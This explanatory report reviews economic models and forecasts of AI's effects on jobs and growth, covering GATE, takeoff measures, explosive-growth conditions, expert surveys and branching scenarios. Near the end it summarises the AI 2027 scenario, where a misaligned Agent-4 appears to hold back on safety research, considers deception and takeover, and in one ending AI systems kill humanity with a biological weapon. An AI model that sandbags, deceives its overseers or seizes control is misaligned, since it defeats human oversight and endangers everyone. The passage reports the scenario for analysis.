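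AI is also only part of the reason finding a job has become harder. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated how much different groups of workers contributed to the fall, between July 2023 and March 2026, in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The rate fell most for people in occupations exposed to AI who had almost always been employed. But few unemployed people are in this group, so it accounts for at most a third of the total fall, while less exposed workers account for about half. The exposure scores date from 2020, before chatbots spread, so some workers may be in the wrong group.

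Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to employers' growing demand for AI skills. This demand is a different problem from automation, because young people can learn the skills but can't recover tasks that software has taken over.

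The effects may be starting to reach slightly older workers. In November 2026, ADP's research arm found that the number of people aged 26 to 30 in exposed jobs had fallen by 3.4 percent in a year, according to EuroZprávy.cz. Some of that fall could come from the smaller groups of younger workers in recent years moving into this age range. A similar fall among people in their forties would be much harder to explain that way.

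## When AI speeds up its own progress

Most of the scenarios so far fix in advance how fast the automated share of tasks rises. Other models calculate the share from spending on AI, and in them AI's contribution to output and research drives further AI progress. The idea that AI could speed up its own progress is decades old. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion".

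Such a loop may explode, or each round of progress may lead to a smaller one. Much of the modelling is about which happens.

### From computing power to automated tasks

Epoch AI's model of the world economy, *GATE* (2025), uses investment to calculate the share of tasks automated. Each year an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output people consume. The rest goes into computing hardware, research on better chips, research on better AI software, and ordinary capital such as factories.

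Hardware and software together determine "effective compute". If new software needs half as many calculations for the same result, the existing chips provide twice as much effective compute. The planner uses some of it to train new AI models and the rest to run them.

Training determines which tasks AI can do. The rule is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

where f is the share of tasks that AI can automate and f₀ is its starting value. C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI model, C₀ is the level at which the share starts to rise, and T is the level at which AI can do every task. Below C₀ the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 100 percent.

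The FLOP gap is the distance from C₀ to T in powers of ten. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. Suppose machines do 10 percent of tasks at the start and the gap is 5, so that full automation takes 100,000 times C₀. Each tenfold increase in compute then automates another 18 percent of all tasks, compared with 9 percent if the gap is 10.

Korinek and Suh's AGI paths follow a similar logarithmic rule, but they assume computing power grows at a fixed rate. In GATE, computing power grows faster if people invest more.

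Epoch AI sets f₀ by matching the share of income that the simulated economy spends on computing to the real economy's share, not by counting tasks. That makes f₀ a different measure from the 1.4 percent at which the 2026 model starts.

Running the AI models determines how much work they do. GATE measures this in digital workers, the number of people it would take to do the same amount of a task:

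digital workers = compute assigned to the task / compute needed to match one person

If matching one bookkeeper takes 10^16 operations a second and the planner assigns 10^21 to bookkeeping, the world gains 100,000 digital bookkeepers. Harder tasks need more compute per worker. An AI model can also do tasks somewhat beyond its training by calculating for longer on each one, up to a limit. A larger training run therefore uses more compute upfront but can reduce the compute needed for difficult tasks later.

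Tasks in GATE are complements, so work that still needs people holds back total output. By default, displaced workers move immediately to the remaining human tasks, but an alternative setting assumes they never work again. According to the paper, this choice usually has only a modest effect on the path of growth.

Higher output then pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks. Epoch AI calls this an automation feedback loop.

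### GATE's results and what they assume

In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, a figure the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* notes with some disbelief. That growth depends on enormous early investment, including the $25 trillion that the planner would have put into AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* compares that sum with the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

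The planner spends so much because the potential return is so large. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of it. If AI captured even a quarter of that pay, it would earn back $25 trillion in two years, before running costs.

The world didn't invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, so the 23 percent for 2027 isn't a forecast for the actual economy. The default run is more useful for estimating how much investment would be worthwhile if everyone knew that full automation was coming. Epoch AI concluded from its results that explosive growth was possible in a wider range of scenarios than it had thought. But its *Announcing GATE* also gives the model's immediate use of 20 percent of world output as an example of an unrealistic prediction.

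Two optional settings in GATE make the planner invest more cautiously. One reduces research spending by having the planner ignore part of the benefit that discoveries bring to others. The other makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The planner then considers several possible paths and discards those that events rule out, which tends to delay investment. Even with this setting, the true path always ends in full automation. GATE therefore assumes that the automated share can reach 100 percent and calculates when it does.

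The paper lists many limitations, some of which make the results too cautious and others too dramatic. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would raise growth further. Epoch AI omitted it partly because including it often makes growth go to infinity, which the model's method can't handle.

On the other side, the model treats AI software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although many tasks would also need robots. It also leaves out shortages of training data. Moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. A single measure of effective compute can't capture this limit, or the difference between software that reduces the compute needed for existing abilities and software that makes new ones possible.

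In GATE, the list of tasks never changes, and AI always automates them in the same order. Higher spending can lead AI to automate nursing sooner, for example, but not before an easier task. GATE also has no wages, prices or competing companies, so researchers can't use it to work out how workers would fare or whether rivalry between AI developers would speed up investment.

### Measuring a takeoff

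The FLOP gap in GATE comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Davidson proposed measuring a takeoff by the time between when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. His central estimate was about three years.

Under GATE's rule, with a starting share of 10 percent and a FLOP gap of 5, going from 20 to 100 percent of tasks automated takes about 4.4 tenfold increases in effective compute. At one tenfold increase a year, the takeoff lasts about 4.4 years. If AI-assisted research and higher spending raised the pace to thirtyfold a year, it would last about three years. With a FLOP gap of 10, both times would double.

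Davidson measures the share of tasks that AI could automate, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 model is the affected share, which in mid-2026 was 14 percent of human work, or 22 percent of cognitive work. These figures don't mean the takeoff has begun, because the affected share also includes tasks that AI only helps with. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 80 percent of cognitive work by the start of 2030, a rise of about 17 percentage points a year. Davidson's central estimate implies a faster rise of about 27 points a year.

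Later models have changed parts of the framework. Davidson assumed growth rates for AI spending, whereas GATE calculates the spending that would be best for a typical household. GATE also defines its starting point more loosely, as the moment when the automated share begins to rise noticeably, which could be at 10 or 20 percent. In later work with three economists, Davidson separates AI software from other fields of research and examines when progress in one speeds up the others.

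### When research is automated too

A pharmaceutical company might automate most of its manufacturing while people still design its drugs, or the reverse. Models of self-accelerating progress therefore need one automated share for producing goods and another for producing ideas. Korinek and Suh call the share for goods Φ, as in their main model, and the share for research Γ (gamma). They find that growth accelerates without limit once

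Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

The remaining symbol, θ (theta), describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive θ means existing knowledge makes the next advance easier, while a negative θ means each advance takes more work because the easy discoveries are already gone. When technology improves by 1 percent, research has to increase by (1 − θ) percent to keep progress at the same rate.

Suppose machines do 90 percent of production tasks and 50 percent of research tasks, and that 1 − θ is 3, close to the 3.1 used in the 2026 model, which comes from a study of past research. If technology improves by 1 percent, output rises and people invest part of the extra income in more machines. These raise output further, which leads to more investment, until capital has grown by 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 percent. Because machines do half of the research, 10 percent more of them raise research by about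 5 percent. Only 3 percent more research is needed to maintain the pace of progress, so progress speeds up. The condition gives the same answer, since 0.5/(0.1 × 3) is about 1.7, which is above 1.

If machines did only 60 percent of production tasks, the same 1 percent improvement would lead to 2.5 percent more capital and 1.25 percent more research, which wouldn't be enough to keep progress from slowing down.

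| Production tasks automated, percent | Research tasks that must also be automated, percent, if 1 − θ = 3 | If 1 − θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Not possible | 40 |
| 70 | 90 | 30 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 90 | 30 | 10 |
| 95 | 15 | 5 |

With 60 percent of production automated and ideas this hard to find, even fully automated research wouldn't cause runaway growth. But as the automated share of production, Φ, approaches 100 percent, almost any amount of automated research is enough to cause it. Runaway growth can therefore come from automating production as well as from automating research.

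The condition is easier to meet than in Korinek and Suh's main model. Their proof sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which lets extra machines partly make up for a shortage of people. At 0.5, the value in the main model, the remaining human tasks would hold back output more, and adding capital would raise output little unless automation also continued. The proof also assumes that people save a constant fraction of income and that machines never wear out.

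In a simulation with a more flexible production function and households that choose how much to save, output still becomes infinite shortly after year 10. Infinite output is impossible, and Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources such as minerals or energy to eventually hold back both production and research. This version of the model leaves out those limits.

Wages do much better when AI speeds up its own progress than in the main AGI scenarios, where they collapse and stay low. A worker still earns at least A, the general level of technology, and automated research makes A rise ever faster. Wages can therefore recover even after machines have ended the scarcity of labour, although workers' share of income keeps falling.

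### Research fields that speed each other up

Better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers train AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such effects as a network of research fields. Research in one field can become more productive through advances in other fields or through automation.

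The network has a technological loop, in which better technology makes research more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI software lets the same computers do 1 percent more software research and raises output enough to pay for another 0.3 percent. If keeping up the pace of progress takes 1.2 percent more research, the technological loop alone is too weak, but the two loops together provide 1.3 percent and progress accelerates. If it takes 1.4 percent, the two loops together fall short and progress slows. A small change in how fast ideas get harder to find can therefore make the difference between ordinary and explosive growth, and economists can't measure that rate very precisely.

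Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other fields 5 percent automated, growth goes to infinity within six years. The 5 percent is very low, since people could still do nearly all research outside software, but full automation of software research is a much more demanding assumption.

In the model, bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. A sceptic could accept the model and still doubt that AI will take over the hardest research tasks quickly.

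### Why the 2026 model finds so small an effect

Faster research hardly matters in the 2026 model, although Anton Korinek co-wrote both it and the network paper. Even in the extreme case, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

In the 2026 model, research spending is about 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024, and this share rises slowly with or without AI. AI helps research only by growing the economy, which increases the research budget. In the extreme case, the research budget in 2030 is about 32 percent higher than it would be without AI.

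Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year. A budget 32 percent higher for a whole year would raise that to about 2.2 percent, leaving the stock about half a percent larger at the end of the year than it would otherwise have been. Most of the extra GDP in the extreme case comes in the last two years, so there is little time for such gains to add up.

Ideas also get harder to find. If the research budget stayed 32 percent higher forever, the stock of ideas would eventually be only about 10 percent larger, and that would take decades. Korinek and colleagues base this on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors.

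The third cause is the 2026 model's assumption that discoveries make people better at their work but never make AI better. Discoveries don't increase the number of tasks AI can affect or the saving on each task. GATE and the network model both let discoveries improve AI, and a self-reinforcing loop can't start without that connection.

Anthropic reports that more than one economist who reviewed a draft argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. It accepts that many of the reviewers' criticisms point to real limitations. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect "likely a lower bound". They also say the scenarios already include self-improving AI, because its benefits are "hard-coded" into the gain per task.

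In the extreme case, the gain per task rises from 0.45 in mid-2026 to 0.80 in 2030. If it stayed at 0.45, TFP would rise by about 7.4 log points instead of 12.2, according to the model's formula. The assumed improvement in AI therefore adds nearly 5 points, more than ten times as much as the extra ideas add.

The reply works well for estimating how rich the economy would be in 2030 if AI improved that much. Anyone who expects faster self-improvement can enter a larger gain. But the model takes that gain as given, so it can't show whether progress would speed up or slow down afterwards. It also leaves out discoveries that don't make existing tasks cheaper, such as a new drug or a better battery. The reviewers' objection is strongest for these discoveries, and it would matter more over 20 years than over four.

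The two papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. If AI fully automated software research at the end of 2028, an explosion within six years could come as late as 2034, well after the period the 2026 model covers.

### How much AI research AI does now

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work.

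Anthropic's own models rated how far Claude had led each piece of work. Models can assess far more work than people could review, but a model may judge work too generously if it shares the blind spots of the model that did it. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, the increase is probably better evidence than the exact level.

The choice of measure matters here as much as it does for the economy. Also in August, according to Wilmers and colleagues, AI agents worked about 86 percent of the combined hours of agents and employees at Anthropic. The two figures are compatible because an agent can work for many hours on a project that a person leads.

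Neither is a share of the economy's tasks. AI research is a tiny part of all work, and Anthropic does only some of it. If AI research made up 1 percent of human work, and Claude or its rivals led 26 percent of that research everywhere, they would be leading about a quarter of 1 percent of human work. The rest of the economy could still be using very little AI.

The 26 percent isn't a value for Γ either, because Γ covers every field of research, including those that depend on clinical trials or telescopes. The 26 percent figure is closest to the share of software research that is automated in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which is 100 percent, with no need for human supervision.

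Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, doesn't expect AI to reach that point in 2026, but thinks a model could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a smaller model. The most advanced models may take longer because they cost more and depend on the hard work of many people. According to Lermen (2026), Clark sees a 60 percent chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

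According to CSET, some observers think today's use of AI in research shows that the loop Good described has begun, while others see AI as an ordinary tool in work that people still direct. The share of work led by AI isn't enough to settle this, because the speed of research also depends on the remaining work. If the 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would finish ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times as fast, unless the last 1 percent included waiting for an experiment that AI couldn't speed up.

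## What economists, forecasters and the public expect

To combine scenarios with people's judgment, researchers can describe several levels of AI progress, then ask how likely each one is and what growth or employment would follow. Or they can ask only about inputs, such as how much work AI will be able to do, and use a model to calculate the results. The two approaches give quite different pictures of what people expect.

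### Three levels of AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for the forecasts directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 401 members of the US public and 38 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Everyone read three descriptions of AI in 2030:

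| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | Does half of the jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all of the jobs that take five days | Outperforms every freelancer |
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Makes fast advances in solar cells in automated labs | Does years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as a person | Help in any home or factory |

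An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how much firms use it, so respondents had to make their own assumptions about adoption.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress an average chance of 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. A quarter of economists put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more.

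The 14 percent may already be out of date. In February 2026 a separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey and gave rapid progress better odds:

| Median chance of rapid progress, percent | Main survey | February 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10 | 20 |
| AI experts | 15 | 23 |
| Superforecasters | 10 | 15 |
| Public | 19 | 20 |

Opinions may have shifted over the winter, or the panel may simply contain different kinds of people. Karger and colleagues can't tell which.

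The survey's sample is also unusual. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the economists came from the group recruited for being well known. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for other differences between people who are willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts and those who aren't.

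### Growth and jobs at each level

| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Labour force participation, 2030, percent | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| Labour force participation, 2050, percent | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 58.3 |
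| Unemployment, 2030, percent | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Labour share, 2030, percent | 55 | 54 | 52 | 54.3 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030, percent | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 10.1 |

Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The forecast for 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, a difference of about 11 million people.

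The overall growth forecasts are consistent with the probabilities. Weighting the three growth rates for 2025–2029 by the average probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percent. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28 percent, the result would rise only to 2.6 percent. These economists' growth forecast depends little on how fast AI progresses, because they expect even very capable AI to add little more than one percentage point to annual growth.

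*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, lists the reasons respondents gave for lower growth forecasts. Electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population or trade wars could offset some of the gains. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these factors.

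Under rapid AI progress, the median economist's 80 percent range for economic growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent a year. The range for labour force participation in 2050 is 45.5 to 61 percent. At 45.5 percent, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

The groups differ most over the long run. For 2045–2049 under rapid progress, the median growth forecast is 3.5 percent among economists, 4.0 among superforecasters, 4.5 among the public and 5.3 among AI experts. AI experts also expect 8 percent unemployment and a labour share of 40 percent in 2050, while economists expect 6 percent and 45 percent. Superforecasters expect AI to assist with 33 percent of working hours by then, about half the economists' figure, yet they forecast slightly faster growth than economists do.

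### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham, who collected published growth estimates, concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Individual economists' own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 79 percent of the variation, disagreement among economists about growth at a given level for 16 percent, and disagreement about how likely rapid progress is for only 0.3 percent.

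That last number is so small partly because these economists expect similar growth whatever AI can do. If rapid progress adds about a percentage point to growth, changing its probability from 5 to 20 percent barely changes the overall forecast. In an invented example in the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6 to 8 percent under rapid progress and about 2 percent otherwise, and differences between the scenarios account for 89 percent of the variation. Cunningham could therefore still be right about a wider group that includes people who expect growth of 18 percent a year after AGI.

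Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may also be disagreement about AI, because two people can read the same description and imagine different systems. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small. Respondents who departed from the descriptions in their written explanations mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

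### From eight tasks to a GDP figure

Korinek and colleagues asked the public about inputs and let the 2026 model do the economics. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult put their questions to 10,980 US adults. The main question was when AI would be able to do each of these tasks as well as a skilled professional:

1. Write everyday emails and documents for a business
2. Keep a small company's books each month
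3. Fill in someone's tax return correctly
4. Draft and negotiate a standard contract
5. Develop a software product and keep it running
6. Carry out a scientific study and get it published
7. Run a profitable online business with no employees
8. Make a Nobel-level scientific discovery

Three quarters of respondents expected AI to manage emails by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. Another 40 percent said AI would never make such a discovery.

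The number of tasks determines the affected share. All eight count as 95 percent of cognitive work, since some of it will probably stay in person, and cognitive work is 62 percent of all human work. The median respondent chose six tasks, which gives

m = 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44

Four more questions supplied the other inputs:

| Question | Median answer | Value in the model | Substantial case |
|---|---|---|---|
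| How many of the eight tasks can AI do by 2030? | Six | m = 0.44 | 0.30 |
| For what share of the tasks it can do will people use it? | 40 percent | d = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Will AI work alone or with a person? | About half and half | ψ = 0.47 | 0.75 |
| How much time does it save on a task that suits it? | About a third | a = 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How long will a displaced worker need to find a job in a new occupation? | Eight months | Search discount = 0.064 | 0.08 |

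Running the model separately on each person's answers gave the median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and a median unemployment rate of 4.6 percent. This required answers to all five questions, which only 3,259 people had given. Many of the others had received a version of the survey about 2027, and some had answered "not sure". People who are sure about all five questions may have different views from everyone else.

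The 8.6 percent also differs from the gain of about 10 percent that the model's formulas give for someone with all five median answers. The model multiplies the inputs, so the result depends on which answers each person combines, and few people are near the median on every question.

The model bases its gain per task in 2030 on a question about time savings, which asked people to think of a task that suits today's AI. People who expect AI to get much better at saving time had no way to include that in their answers.

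### 27 percent or 71 percent?

The survey also asked employed people what share of their working hours goes to tasks that AI will be able, by 2030, to do about as well as they can. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, but their answers to the list of eight tasks implied 71 percent.

If 27 percent is right for all cognitive work, the affected share in 2030 is 0.27 × 0.62, or about 0.17, which is below even the modest case's 0.2. With the other median answers unchanged, the model's formulas give a GDP gain of about 4 percent instead of 10.

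Korinek and colleagues note that people commonly expect new technology to affect other people's work more than their own. Workers may be overestimating themselves, but they also know things about their jobs that a list of tasks leaves out, such as which customer will complain and whose approval a contract needs. An accountant could reasonably believe that AI will be able to prepare tax returns and still expect to spend most of the week on other work.

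The scale is a weak point because it counts each of the eight tasks as about 12 percent of cognitive work. Emails, bookkeeping and tax returns together make up 36 percent, although they surely account for much less of the pay for cognitive work. Winning a Nobel Prize adds no more than emails do, although someone who thinks AI will make discoveries at that level presumably thinks it will be able to do a great deal else.

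However, both questions cover only what AI can do as well as a person, while the affected share should also include work that AI merely helps with. The 27 percent figure therefore understates the affected share by an unknown amount. The value of m implied by people's beliefs could lie almost anywhere between 0.17 and 0.44, or even higher.

### Do the forecasts fit the models?

The 15.4 percent growth in the extreme case is for a single year, while Karger and colleagues asked for a five-year average. Converting the 2026 model's results to the same basis makes the gap smaller, but it is still large:

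| | Economists, rapid progress | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029, percent a year | 3.3 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| TFP growth, 2025–2029, percent a year | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Employment lost to AI by 2030, percent | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Fall in labour share due to AI by 2030, points | 3 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 14.8 |

The economists' figures for employment and the labour share are the differences between their forecasts for the rapid and slow scenarios. Their figure for total factor productivity (TFP) covers only private business outside farming.

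The economists gave the 14 percent probability to a level of AI ability, and the growth they expect from it is closer to the substantial case, so the figure should not be read as the probability of the extreme case. In their combined forecasts, growth has only a one in ten chance of exceeding 6.4 percent a year even under rapid progress, and the extreme case requires 7.9 percent. Yet the description of rapid progress includes capable robots, which the extreme case leaves out.

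The economists expect more TFP growth than in the substantial case but less GDP growth, partly because they expect far more people to stop working. They may also expect investors to supply less new capital than the model assumes, which would be reasonable. However, these forecasts are medians from separate questions, so they may not be consistent with each other.

Timing explains some of the gap with the extreme case. If AI reaches the rapid level only in 2030, most of the years in the five-year average have weaker AI. But timing can't explain the forecast for the late 2040s, when economists still expect growth of only 3.5 percent even though such AI would have existed for at least 15 years.

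Some models support a growth forecast as low as 3.5 percent. Compounding the economists' forecasts from 2025 gives an economy about 40 percent larger in 2050 under rapid progress than under slow progress. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, with their elasticity of 0.3, output rises by about 40 percent if tasks that receive 55 percent of spending become free. "Most tasks" could mean roughly that share. The forecast doesn't fit Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, in which machines do every task and growth reaches 18 percent. An economist who expects 3.5 percent is in effect predicting that important work will still need people, or that something outside these models, such as regulation, will hold AI back.

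Another possible explanation, which Karger and colleagues raise, is that respondents stayed close to the past because the survey showed them charts of it. The public's answers give this some support. Asked directly, members of the public forecast growth of 2.4 percent a year for 2025–2029, and 3.5 percent under rapid progress. The model inputs that US adults gave Korinek and colleagues imply about 3.7 percent, without assuming rapid progress. The two surveys reached different people several months apart, and a direct forecast also allows for recessions and trade wars, which the model ignores. But people may also accept that AI will do a lot of work without calculating what that would mean for GDP.

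## Branching scenarios and how they are used

A forecaster who gives rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance also needs to know what evidence should change that number, and branching scenarios can help. They start with events common to every path, then split at a branch point, which can be an event, a decision or a measurement. Each path would lead to different observations, so people can check which one fits as data come in.

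### Why paths split

Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual path differs from their AGI paths in whether there is a hardest human task. This is a technical question, so nobody can choose the answer, though research might reveal it sooner.

Other paths split because of a decision, such as whether a government lets a company keep running an AI system that may be dangerous. The odds of each branch then depend partly on people who may have read the scenario.

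The two futures from the IMF's workshop have the same technology but differ in how fast it spreads. Splits like this rarely happen on a specific date, because thousands of firms make their own choices and the paths diverge gradually. The 2026 model's three curves also diverge gradually after mid-2026.

In practice, it can be hard to tell why paths diverge. Hospitals might be slow to adopt AI because it makes too many mistakes, or because the law requires a doctor's signature. A survey would show low adoption in both cases, but a better AI model would help only with the mistakes.

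### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known branching story about AI is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Its main number is how many weeks of ordinary progress in AI algorithms the company makes in one week. That number is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. The story doesn't track the share of the economy's tasks that AI performs.

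By then OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Its safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. When the researchers add random noise to Agent-4's workings, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. None of this is proof, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

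In October 2027 someone leaks the researchers' memo to the press. The US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, and the scenario branches on their decision about whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain carries on, and its AI systems gain control of more and more of the economy. Once there are enough robots to replace human workers, the systems kill everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the US pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to AI systems whose reasoning people can read. The result is a superintelligence that obeys a small group of officials and OpenBrain leaders. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the *AI 2027* team's later work, sum up the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

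Agent-4 is misaligned in both endings, so the story compares two decisions under a single technical fact. The real committee members wouldn't know that fact, and would have to consider four cases:

| | Agent-4 is misaligned | Agent-4 is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain carries on | Race ending | Not in the story; OpenBrain keeps its lead safely |
| OpenBrain slows down | Slowdown ending | Not in the story; OpenBrain gives up some of its lead for nothing |

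A reader who sees only the left column will find the choice easy. Someone who disagrees with the story's lesson probably thinks the right column is more likely, or that China would gain more from a slowdown than it does in the story.

The two endings also don't have equal standing as predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, without aiming for a particular conclusion, and arrived at the race ending. They added the other to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same premises. They recommend neither ending. They also say their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and that the advances they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

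### What its authors have revised

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster estimate that AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. The branch point comes 30 months after the story's publication in April 2025. Reaching it would take 33 months at 90 percent of the story's pace, until January 2028, and 43 months at 70 percent, until November 2028. These dates assume that the ratio stays constant, which is doubtful because progress in the story keeps accelerating.

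The grades for particular events are more useful. The team considers the early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. It considers the mid-2026 section less accurate, because in the story China merges its AI projects into a single national effort, which hasn't happened. Public concern about AI has also grown more slowly than the team predicted, at least on the survey measure it chose.

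The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later after AI 2027 was published. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland saw an even chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between the publication of AI 2027 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. By the mid-2026 update, the team's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

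In that update, the team also began basing its forecasts on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Anyone who expects governments to intervene should therefore expect later dates than the team gives.

In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which follows a path that *AI 2027* had left out. The US and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team recommends such a deal, and that Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Plan A* is thus advice as well as a scenario, whereas the team had described *AI 2027* purely as an attempt at prediction.

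### What the 2026 model implies for January 2028

The 2026 model gives numbers that people can check, though it has no committee or dramatic decision. In mid-2026, the AI-performed share is 1.4 percent in all three scenarios. A year and a half later, the logistic curves in the substantial scenario give an affected share of 20.1 percent and a diffusion share of 19.3 percent, which multiply to an AI-performed share of 3.9 percent.

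| At the start of 2028 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m), percent | 16.4 | 20.1 | 29.5 |
| Diffusion share (d), percent | 13.6 | 19.3 | 25.3 |
| AI-performed share, percent | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| AI-performed share as a multiple of mid-2026 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Firms using AI, percent, if they increase in line with d | 24 | 35 | 46 |
| Cognitive employment, percent below the no-AI path | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
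| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 1 | 4 | 13 |

The last two rows come from the model's formulas, assuming workers can change occupation immediately. The row on firms starts from the 18 percent that the Census Bureau found at the end of 2025.

With more than 100,000 responses, the Census survey would have a random error well under one point, small enough to distinguish the modest scenario (24 percent of firms) from the substantial one (35 percent). But when the bureau changed its question, the reported share jumped from 10 to 18 percent, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two scenarios. A new wording in 2027 could therefore be mistaken for a change of scenario.

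Even with the same wording, if firms that already use AI start using it for three times as many tasks, the economy could be on the extreme path while the share of firms using AI barely changes.

No current survey measures the share of tasks performed by AI well enough to reveal such a change. The true starting share could be two or three times the model's 1.4 percent, so a first accurate reading of 4 percent in 2028 might mean rapid growth or almost none. Economists could avoid part of this problem by measuring the share the same way in both years and calculating the growth between them. A method that always captures half the true share would still show whether it had risen 1.6-fold or 5.3-fold.

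### How a reading changes the odds

Suppose an economist gives the modest scenario a 60 percent chance and the substantial and extreme scenarios 20 percent each. Suppose also that a survey in January 2028 estimates the share of tasks performed by AI at 5 percent, which is between the values for the substantial and extreme scenarios. Surveys of this quality come within a factor of 1.35 of the truth about two thirds of the time.

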